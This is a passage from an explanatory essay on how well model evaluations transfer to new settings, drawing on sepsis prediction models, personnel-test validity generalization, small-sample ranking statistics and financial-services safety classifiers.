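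A shift may preserve the ranking of models when it affects them all alike, and *OODBench* (2026) offers some support for this. Unfamiliar images lowered the performance of nine vision-language models by fairly similar amounts, while the variance between models was 4.6 times as large for losses on images that were simply hard. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from only nine models.

A change of domain can affect models differently if some have had more practice at one kind of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that language models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. The rankings agreed much better after the models adapted briefly to each task by reinforcement learning, without the usual training data. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how familiar the models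 were with each kind of task. Neither test measured safety, but safety rankings could be distorted in the same way if one developer had trained its model on prompts like those in a popular safety test. A bank choosing a model might care most about the ranking after adaptation if it plans to fine-tune the model, but it needs the ranking before adaptation if it will use the model unchanged.

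## How well do clinical prediction models work at other hospitals?

Medicine has far more experience with transfer than AI safety has, because hospitals have used each other's risk formulas for decades. A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will get one, using facts such as age, blood pressure and test results. Researchers can then compare the predictions with who fell ill. Collins and colleagues mention more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but say that doctors routinely use very few prediction models.

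A model usually looks better on the patients whose data it was built on than on new patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts death after injury, using four real predictors and ten that were noise. When the model was built on few patients, its AUC on those same patients ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, while a model built on all 20,207 patients had an AUC of about 0.82. Internal validation can correct for this, but it can't measure how well the model works at a hospital where the patients are older or the laboratory uses different equipment.

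Medical researchers therefore also test models on new patients. In temporal validation, the patients come from the same or a similar setting in a different period, and in geographic validation they come from other hospitals. In domain validation, researchers deliberately choose a different setting, for example by testing a model for adults on children. Moving an evaluation from a public chatbot to a bank is probably closer to domain validation than to geographic validation, so the bank should perhaps expect worse results than most of those below.

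### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of all American patients, built a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

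The alerts were not much use either. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, at a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of alerts were right, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined its labels. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used clinical criteria and didn't credit the model for alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. This difference is largely concept shift, but it also means Epic built its model to predict when doctors would recognise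 sepsis, which is of little help to them.

A later study of 77,000 patients at the same health system measured the effect of timing. When researchers used predictions from the whole stay, the model gave patients with sepsis higher scores than those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before doctors ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

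The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse at some hospitals than at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in earlier validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's own best figure. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

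*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert, and 7.6% of its alerts were right. If sepsis at any point in the stay counts, the same alerts caught about 42% of cases and 31% were right. Nearly 98% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, but random alerts would have done just as well. A safety evaluation could produce an equally uninformative statistic wherever unsafe responses are rare.

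Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems, the study found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
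|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of all patients who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, so this is a fairly successful external validation. The alert threshold probably transfers less well. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases, unless hardly any of them scored between 14 and 37. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, so its alerts were not the most reliable even though it had the highest AUC.

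The second version also beat the first in all four health systems, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The ranking of the two versions transferred better than their accuracy did. However, each health system had fine-tuned the second version on its own past patients, so the study can't show how the model would do without local training. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

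A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined, even when the hospitals and patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits in one hospital group. The second version of the model had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the clinical definition used to train it, and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance. The number of visits classified as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

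### What the large surveys found

Surveys of many models are better evidence of what is typical than one famous model, which could be an unlucky choice. A team at Tufts reviewed 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease. According to slides from OHDSI (2021), a network of health-data researchers, about 60% had never been externally validated, and 86% had never had their calibration checked on outside data.

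When researchers tested the models on new patients, 81% of the AUCs were lower than in the original data. The median loss of discrimination was 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the old ones, 9.0% when they were somewhat related and 17.2% when they were only distantly related. Yet in each group, at least a quarter of the validations showed no loss. The same model's performance could also vary widely between validations. CHADS2, a short score for patients with an irregular heartbeat, had AUCs from 0.51 to 0.87 in 37 validations.

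Newer reviews suggest that many models still aren't tested on outside data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found external validation in 14 of 47 studies. The losses in performance varied here too, with one model's AUC falling from 0.902 to 0.889 and another's from 0.787 to 0.656. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 29 studies reported discrimination on outside data. External testing was rarer for chronic kidney disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 169 studies, 17 tested a model at another place or institution, four used an independent group of patients and 12 assessed calibration. Only 46 of the 169 clearly predicted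 future outcomes, and most of the others detected disease that was already present.

Chekroud and colleagues, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), tested models across several trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted patients' outcomes accurately within the trial they were trained on, but did no better than chance in other trials. Training on several trials and testing on the one left out didn't help. Most clinical prediction models probably transfer better than this. But the outcomes here were clinicians' ratings of symptoms, which resemble safety labels more than deaths or blood tests do.

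### Prediction intervals

An average over many studies can hide the result that matters most to a particular hospital. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 31 models for a dangerous blood pressure disorder of pregnancy. Average sensitivity (recall) was 0.81, but it was 0.68 among the seven models with external validation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.83 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.25 to 0.94.

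The confidence interval describes how precisely we know the average. The prediction interval is the range in which we should expect the result from a new, similar setting to fall, and its usual formula is

average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of true performance between settings, SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is about 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few. Researchers usually calculate the interval on a transformed scale so its limits stay between 0 and 1. Adding studies shrinks SE but not τ². A hospital adopting one of these models could therefore catch 94% of cases or only 25%, even if researchers knew the average exactly. Estimating τ² without mistaking noise for real variation is a separate problem.

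The fall from 0.81 to 0.68 is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven models are among the 31, so the comparison is between groups of models rather than between the same models at different hospitals. The confidence intervals overlap, and each study used its own threshold. The average AUC was 0.91 in both groups. The prediction interval also mixes differences between models with differences between hospitals.

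*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the performance of one model of covid-19 deaths varied across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The model's average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration was much less stable. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model could predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

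### When a correct model gets a lower AUC

AUC depends on the patients as well as the model. Suppose a model gives exactly the right risks at two hospitals. At the first, 100 patients have a 10% risk and 100 have a 50% risk, so 60 of the 200 fall ill. At the second, 100 patients have a 20% risk and 100 have a 40% risk, so again 60 fall ill. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one patient who fell ill and one who didn't. With ties counting half, the AUCs are:

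First hospital: (50 × 90 + ½ × (10 × 90 + 50 × 50)) / 8,400 = 0.74

Second hospital: (40 × 80 + ½ × (20 × 80 + 40 × 60)) / 8,400 = 0.62

The model is no worse at the second hospital. The patients there are more alike, so their risks are harder to tell apart.

The study by Dutta and colleagues includes a real example of such a difference in case mix. Under the clinical definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people who were sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. Including them raised the AUC because a model can easily score someone with a sprained ankle lower than someone with a failing kidney. A test set of bomb recipes and birthday poems would raise an automated judge's AUC in the same way, and that AUC would probably drop on a bank's conversations even if the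 judge's judgment were just as good.

Case mix explains only part of the drop in performance. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 models on data from clinical trials, whose patients tend to resemble each other. Van Calster and colleagues report that the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for the narrower range of patients raised it to 0.68, so case mix accounted for about a third of the loss.

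### Calibration and recalibration

AUC can also stay the same when the predicted risks are badly wrong, as it did for the classifier whose scores were all halved. Suppose a third hospital has the same patients as the first, but its laboratory equipment gives higher readings. The model predicts 20% for the patients whose true risk is 10%, and 69% for those whose true risk is 50%. It still ranks the patients in the same order, so AUC is still 0.74. But the predicted risks add up to 89 patients falling ill, and only 60 do.

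EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. At first, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. Ten years later, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Its discrimination, or ability to rank patients by risk, showed no systematic decline, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85. Van Calster and colleagues observe that calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time.

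Calibration is also easier to repair. Write *p* for the predicted risk and logit(*p*) for the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Researchers collect outcomes at the new hospital and fit

logit(corrected risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Setting *b* to 1 and fitting only the intercept *a* raises or lowers all the risks together. At the third hospital *a* would be −0.81, which turns the 20% back into 10% and the 69% into 50%. The slope *b* corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The covid-19 model had an average slope of 0.50. With that slope and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and 10% becomes 25%.

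Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients by risk (as long as *b* is positive), so recalibration cannot improve a poor AUC. Recalibration would have helped EuroSCORE, but not the first Epic model, whose main fault was failing to distinguish patients with sepsis from the rest before their doctors could.

de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, show how much the diagnosis can vary for one model. They predicted recovery after bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm, using data from 14 studies. Each time they left out one study, fitted the model on the others and tested it on the one left out. AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Intercepts ranged from −1.40 to 0.75, which means that the predicted odds of a bad outcome were about four times too high in one study and half what they should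 have been in another.

They also calculated the AUC that the model would have in each study if its predicted risks were correct. In a trial that admitted only patients in fairly good condition, this expected AUC was 0.68 and the actual AUC was 0.71, so the model did as well as could be expected with such similar patients. In another trial, the expected AUC was 0.78 and the actual AUC was 0.52. De Winkel and colleagues attribute that drop to case mix, but this seems wrong, because case mix would also have lowered the expected AUC. The slope in that trial was only 0.10, which suggests that the model's predictions were almost unrelated to who recovered.

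### Is any model ever "validated"?

Like Collins and colleagues, Van Calster and colleagues object to calling any model validated, and they give several reasons why performance varies. Hospitals have different patients. In a study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Measurements also differ. When seven expert radiologists examined the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. Better measurements can even make a model less accurate if it was built on worse ones. A working model's predictions can also turn out wrong because doctors who act on a warning may prevent the event.

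A single external validation therefore measures a model's performance at only one place and time. Van Calster and colleagues object to journals requiring one with every new model, because this may encourage researchers to report a single favourable result. They concede that good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, but would not guarantee good performance at the next one.

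How much this argument matters in practice depends on how much performance varies. Taken literally, it applies to any measuring instrument, yet people still use thermometers in places where they haven't been tested. An AUC that ranges from 0.52 to 0.84 across 14 studies is reason enough to distrust any one of them.

Youssef and colleagues went further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), proposing that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and keep repeating the test afterwards. The sepsis thresholds of 14 and 37 show why the test should be local, and EuroSCORE shows why it should be repeated. Wong and colleagues also advise every hospital that adopts the second Epic model to check it locally.

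Hospitals still need external validation because they have to choose a model before they have any local results, and evidence from other hospitals can rule out bad candidates. De Winkel and colleagues favour testing across many groups of patients because one site's result can't show how widely performance varies. Local data can also be too scarce. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, so a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis would need 5,000 to 10,000 patients.

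Repeated local tests have another weakness if the model is already in use. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis and would make the model look more accurate than it is. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the model without alerting doctors or showing them its scores. A bank could likewise run a safety classifier on conversations for a few months before anyone acts on its scores.

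The two proposals are more compatible than their titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues themselves recommend a local study before a hospital starts using a model, and monitoring afterwards. It probably makes sense to use results from many sites to choose a model, and local results to set its threshold and correct its calibration.

### Observed outcomes and judgments of safety

Much of this applies to automated judges and safety classifiers, and a bank can recalibrate their probabilities with a sample of labelled conversations. A bank could also easily repeat the sepsis model's mistake by testing a classifier on complete conversations, including the part where an employee steps in to apologise. The classifier may then detect the apology and miss the bad advice that came before it.

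Clinical prediction models differ from safety evaluations mainly in their labels. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital, an outcome that surgeons in Leeds and Dublin agree on. When the model predicts that 7.6% of patients will die and 2.8% do, it is wrong. If a judge calls 7.6% of responses unsafe and the bank's raters call 2.8% unsafe, the judge may be too strict, or the raters may have missed something. Recalibrating the judge to agree with the raters would fix the first problem, but in the second case it would copy the raters' mistakes.

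This is a difference of degree, since medical diagnoses also involve judgment. Sepsis has several competing definitions, and a pneumonia diagnosis depends partly on which radiologist reads the X-ray. But doctors can often check a disputed diagnosis later against a laboratory result or what happened to the patient. Some unsafe responses also have observable consequences, such as a customer losing money on a recommended fund, though the fund's return doesn't reliably show whether the recommendation was reckless. If a response demeans someone or encourages a delusion, there may be no later event that settles whether it was unsafe.

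Safety evaluation has the practical advantage of faster data collection. Raters can label a response the day after an assistant writes it, while validating a model of five-year survival takes five years of follow-up. The bank may still need a lot of labels. If 1% of its assistant's responses are unsafe, a random sample would need 10,000 to 20,000 responses to meet the medical rule of thumb.

The cases also change when the assistant is updated, because the new version writes different responses and its developer may have trained it to do well on the evaluation the bank uses. A bank that has checked its judge on one version therefore can't assume the judge will be as accurate on the next, even if customers ask the same questions. This problem has no close equivalent in medicine, because a new heart model doesn't alter the hearts of the patients it is tested on.

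## How much apparent failure is sampling noise?

Some of the variation in AUC between hospitals is due to chance. A small study would get a different AUC if researchers repeated it on other patients from the same hospital. Psychologists who study hiring overlooked this for about fifty years, and many of the differences they saw between workplaces turned out to be noise.

### A new study for every firm

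In personnel selection, a test is valid if applicants' scores correlate with how well they later do the job, usually as rated by a supervisor. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) describes a belief called situational specificity, which lasted from about 1925 into the 1970s. A test would predict performance in one firm but not in another where the jobs looked identical. Psychologists attributed this to differences in the work that were too subtle for job analysis to detect, and concluded that each firm needed its own expensive validation study.

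In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter challenged this belief, arguing that most of the variation between studies of similar jobs could be an artefact of small samples and imperfect measurement. If so, a firm could sometimes rely on results from elsewhere without running its own study, an approach they called validity generalization.

The argument starts from a standard formula. If the true correlation is ρ and a study has N people, the sampling variance of the observed correlation is about

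(1 − ρ²)² / (N − 1)

The median study in personnel psychology had 68 people. With a true correlation of 0.30, the standard error is (1 − 0.09) / √67 = 0.11, so 95% of studies that size should find a correlation between about 0.08 and 0.52. Sampling error alone could therefore lead one firm to decide that a test was nearly useless and another to decide that the same test was excellent.

Schmidt (1996), in *Statistical Significance Testing and Cumulative Knowledge in Psychology*, used real data to show that sampling noise can look like failure. He took a study of 1,428 people, in which a clerical test correlated 0.22 with job performance, and split it at random into 21 samples of 68. The correlations in these samples ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only eight were statistically significant. A traditional reviewer who thought the samples came from 21 different firms would have said that the test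 worked in eight of them, with an average correlation of 0.33, and failed in the other 13.

### Subtracting the noise

To estimate how much validity really varies, researchers calculate

real variance = observed variance − expected sampling variance

Subtracting the variance expected from chance from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ², which makes prediction intervals wide. For Schmidt's 21 samples, the observed variance is 0.0115 and the variance expected from chance alone is 0.0135. The difference is negative, so the estimate is zero, which is correct here.

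The method gave a similar answer for 16 real organisations that used the same test of decision making. Schmidt (2010), in *Detecting and Correcting the Lies That Data Tell*, reports correlations from 0.02 to 0.39, half of them statistically significant, in samples of 24 to 534 people. With larger samples weighted more heavily, the variance of the correlations is 0.00608, of which 0.00594 is expected from sampling error alone. Sampling error accounts for 98% of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.01.

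That figure is less precise than it sounds. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, point out that the formula predicts the average variance that chance produces, and any particular set of studies may have more or less. With only 16 studies, a 95% confidence interval for the real standard deviation runs from 0 to about 0.10. At 0.10, the test's true correlation would be below 0.07 in a tenth of organisations and above 0.33 in another tenth. The data are consistent with the test working equally well everywhere but don't establish that it does.

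Schmidt and colleagues had other evidence for the strong claim that all the variation is artefact. In three projects, one team used the same tests and the same measures of performance in many organisations and checked the data carefully. On average, artefacts explained all the variance between settings. Repeated small studies within a single setting also varied about as much as studies from different settings. But in a large collection of ordinary studies, artefacts explained only 82% of the variance, even after Schmidt and colleagues refined the method, and the remaining standard deviation was 0.106. They attribute the remaining variation to errors that nobody could correct for, such as mistakes in calculation, which may be right but is an assumption.

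The strong claim also fails for some kinds of test and job. DeGeest and Schmidt acknowledge that many later analyses left variation that artefacts couldn't explain. To explain it for job interviews, psychologists studied how far interviewers standardise their questions and scoring. Schmidt himself reports that intelligence tests predict performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. *The Situational Specificity of Validities* shows that correcting for artefacts can even increase the estimated variation between settings. The more modest claim, that a good test usually has some validity in a new firm, has held up much better.

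### The correction that went too far

Sampling error can make a correlation look too high or too low, but two other artefacts mostly make it look too low. One is unreliable measurement. In the 16 organisations, the test had a reliability of 0.80 and the supervisors' ratings 0.50. To correct for this, Schmidt divided the average correlation of 0.20 by √(0.80 × 0.50) and got 0.32.

The other is range restriction. A firm can only observe the performance of people it hired. If it hired the top scorers on a test, their scores will be close together and will correlate less with performance than scores would among all applicants. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *k* is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores, the usual correction is

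corrected *r* = *k* × *r* / √(1 + (*k*² − 1) × *r*²)

A correlation of 0.25 is corrected to 0.36 if the spread of employees' test scores is 67% of the applicants', but only to 0.29 if it is 86%. Researchers have estimated both percentages for the same collection of old studies of a government aptitude test.

Few studies report how much applicants' scores varied, so researchers took the average range restriction from those that did and applied it to all of them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explained in a 2022 technical paper, and again in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), that this correction was too large for most studies and inflated the results. The studies that reported the spread had mostly tested applicants, often using the scores to help decide whom to hire. But about 80% of all studies had tested existing employees, who had usually been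 hired on other grounds. Their scores probably varied almost as much as those of the original applicants.

The revised estimates are often much lower than those in Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary. The last column gives the range that contains the middle 80% of settings, according to Sackett and colleagues' figures.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
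|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Scored questionnaire about the applicant's past | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

The questionnaire has a slightly lower average than the structured interview but a higher low end, so an employer who wants to avoid a bad result might reasonably prefer it. Sackett and colleagues also observe that the best methods tend to be specific to a job, so a bank has some reason to prefer test cases drawn from its assistant's own work.

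Some of the replies were fierce. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) identifies conditions in which range restriction matters even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that these conditions exist but find it implausible that the average study met them, because the firm would have to hire a tenth or fewer of its applicants using a measure that correlates above 0.70 with the test.

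Two other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, argued that studies of applicants and of employees find similar correlations, which suggests that restriction is similar in both. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett and colleagues answer that the important difference is whether the firm used the test to hire. They cite an older review in which cognitive tests had an average correlation of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants when the firm ignored the scores, and 0.26 among applicants when it used them.

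Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, question the supervisors' ratings instead, because cognitive ability predicts several other measures of performance well. Sackett and colleagues agree that their own conclusions apply only to ratings of overall performance. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, trace overcorrection to a different source, the use of national norms where recent data on local applicants would have been right.

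Sackett and colleagues seem to be right on the main point, since nobody has given a good reason to apply one correction to both kinds of study. They usually propose making no correction instead, which must underestimate validity in some cases. The dispute doesn't justify the old way of reading small studies, because the sampling formula doesn't depend on the disputed correction. But it does show that an average over hundreds of studies can be badly wrong if they share a bias. Some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they had wondered what they were doing wrong, because their local studies had never matched the high published values.

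### Comparisons of six models

The small-sample problem is worse in studies of whether AI rankings transfer, because the sample size is the number of models. Such a study may include six or ten systems, compared with the 68 people psychologists had.

With so few, the variance formula is a poor guide because the distribution of possible correlations is lopsided. Statisticians use Fisher's transformation instead:

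z = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 / √(N − 3)

If six models' safety scores in two domains have a correlation of 0.6, then Fisher's z is 0.69, with a standard error of 1 / √3 = 0.58. The 95% interval for z is −0.44 to 1.82, which corresponds to correlations from −0.41 to 0.95. Across models in general, the rankings in the two domains might be nearly identical or somewhat reversed.

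The table shows how slowly this improves. For a buyer who needs a true correlation of at least 0.8, the last column shows how low the observed correlation must be before we can say that the evaluation falls short.

| Number of models | 95% interval when the observed correlation is 0.6 | Observed correlation that rules out 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 | below −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 | below −0.03 |
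| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | below 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 | below 0.49 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 | below 0.68 |

With six models, even an observed correlation of zero doesn't rule out good transfer. The confidence intervals for the correlation are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent draws, while three versions of one developer's model provide roughly as much information as one and a half independent models.

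Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes rank correlations between 15 benchmarks and requires only five shared models for each pair. This low minimum is understandable because developers seldom run every test, but a single low correlation in such a collection means little. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) proposes standard practices for these comparisons, including the use of at least ten models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows that advice and tests fifteen models of widely differing ability. It puts the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at about 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none.

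Comparisons of a small number of models are hard to interpret. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that test the same two skills, scoring software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for the first skill and 0.24 for the second. If we treat the ten as a sample of models, the interval around 0.29 is about −0.23 to 0.68, so the benchmarks might agree fairly well in general. The paper makes a stronger argument than the correlation when it points out that the two benchmarks extract and score answers by incompatible rules. This would explain a real disagreement, though the disagreement would be more about scoring than about skill.

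The other two artefacts from employment testing, unreliable measurement and range restriction, also affect AI comparisons. If safety scores in each domain have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.56. A buyer who compares only the five strongest models restricts the range of scores, as does a firm that hires only top scorers. A low correlation among those five matters for the buyer's choice, but it isn't evidence that the evaluation measures something different in the new domain.

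### What a small comparison can show

A bank may only care about six particular models, in which case it doesn't matter how well they represent models in general. The remaining noise comes from the test cases. If two assistants give unsafe answers 4% and 6% of the time in both domains, and each domain has 300 test cases, the worse assistant will appear safer roughly one time in eight in each domain. The two domains will therefore produce different rankings roughly one time in five, although the true ranking is the same in both.

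*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving each model a confidence interval for its rank, so both assistants might be ranked "first or second". Those intervals may still be too narrow for agents. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the usual formula for percentages predicts, especially when the model acts as an agent.

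More test cases can solve this problem without more models. Suppose one assistant gives 2% unsafe answers and another 6% in the source domain, while in the target domain the figures are 7% and 3%. With 1,000 cases per assistant in each domain, both gaps are more than four standard errors, so the order of the two assistants has almost certainly changed. If a judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 67% on 1,000 cases in each domain, the margin of error on the drop is about 3.5 points. Testing one judge is enough to establish that drop, provided the labels are right, but not to estimate how often other judges would fail.

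A few models can also give good evidence if they keep the same order in many domains. In the study of logging statements, the same two of seven models ranked highest in all six programming languages. If rankings in different languages were unrelated, this would happen by chance about once in four million times.

Small studies are least reliable when they report finding no transfer. With six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.7, only about a third of such studies will reach that, and the rest may report "no significant relationship". Schmidt gives an example from road safety of the harm in treating such results as evidence of no effect. Small studies of hard shoulders, where drivers can pull over, found no significant effect on accidents, so experts concluded that shoulders didn't help, and most states built far fewer of them.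 A later analysis that combined the studies found that shoulders reduced both accidents and deaths.

Combining studies could help with AI evaluations too. Averaging ten comparisons of six models each would reduce the standard error of z from 0.58 to 0.18, and researchers could subtract the expected noise to see whether transfer really differs between pairs of domains. But each comparison would need different models. If all ten used the same six well-known models, those models' peculiarities would affect every result and wouldn't average out.

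## Do failure taxonomies cover specialised fields?

Some failures in a new domain are much too large to be sampling noise. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, gave four safety classifiers 5,898 unsafe questions and requests about finance. The best classifier caught 22% of them, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Developers had built the classifiers mainly to detect harms like violence, sexual content and self-harm. Adding financial harms to the list may not be enough for a bank, because even a complete list can fail if an entry means something different there or if customers describe a familiar harm in unfamiliar language.

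### A taxonomy for finance

Gehrmann's team at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software, compared general taxonomies with the rules that financial firms have to follow. One of these taxonomies, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, lists 13 hazards for open-ended chatbots. It covers three kinds of user: a typical one, a malicious but unsophisticated one, and one at risk of self-harm. Financial advice falls under "specialized advice", which is acceptable under the benchmark as long as the chatbot adds a disclaimer.

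A disclaimer may not help a company that isn't supposed to give advice at all. Fund managers advise clients for a living, but a software vendor whose assistant recommends shares may become subject to the rules for financial advisers. The paper's examples of violations include a recommendation to start with a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds, which many people would call good advice.

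The Bloomberg taxonomy has 14 categories, two of which are left open for the rules of a particular country or product. The table shows seven of the categories, with the general categories the researchers matched to them.

| Bloomberg category | Example of a violation | Matching general category |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services impartiality | Asking whether to buy a certain fund today | Specialised advice |
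| Financial services misconduct | Asking who could provide access to another company's trading desk | None |
| Confidential disclosure | Asking about a company's unannounced products | None |
| Counterfactual narrative | Asking how a named person caused the opioid crisis | None |
| Personally identifiable information | Asking where a named person lives | Privacy |
| Irrelevance | "Should I quit my job?" | None |
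| Social media headline risk | Asking which of two named people would win a cage match | Violence, hate, weapons, drugs, self-harm and others |

Even this taxonomy may need other entries for banks and insurers, as Gehrmann and colleagues note, because they wrote it for investment firms, brokers and their technology vendors. Specialists in finance also disagree on how to divide up the risks. *A Practical Taxonomy for Finance-Specific LLM Risk Detection and Monitoring*, also developed with industry experts, has four broad groups: data exposure, fraud and other malicious practices, advice that oversteps professional limits, and harm to reputation.

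### What the classifiers missed

The test cases came from four red-teaming events on systems that answer financial questions using news and company filings. The participants, who had backgrounds in security, engineering and finance, produced 10,400 inputs, and the systems produced 7,340 outputs. For most of these, three or more trained annotators decided the label by majority vote. The annotators judged 5,898 inputs and 772 outputs unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no classifier should flag.

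The researchers first ran each classifier with its own taxonomy, then added financial categories to its instructions.

| | Recall on inputs | Recall on outputs | Ordinary queries flagged | Recall on inputs, categories added | Ordinary queries flagged, categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.2% | 0.23 | 5.2% |
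| AEGIS | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.8% |
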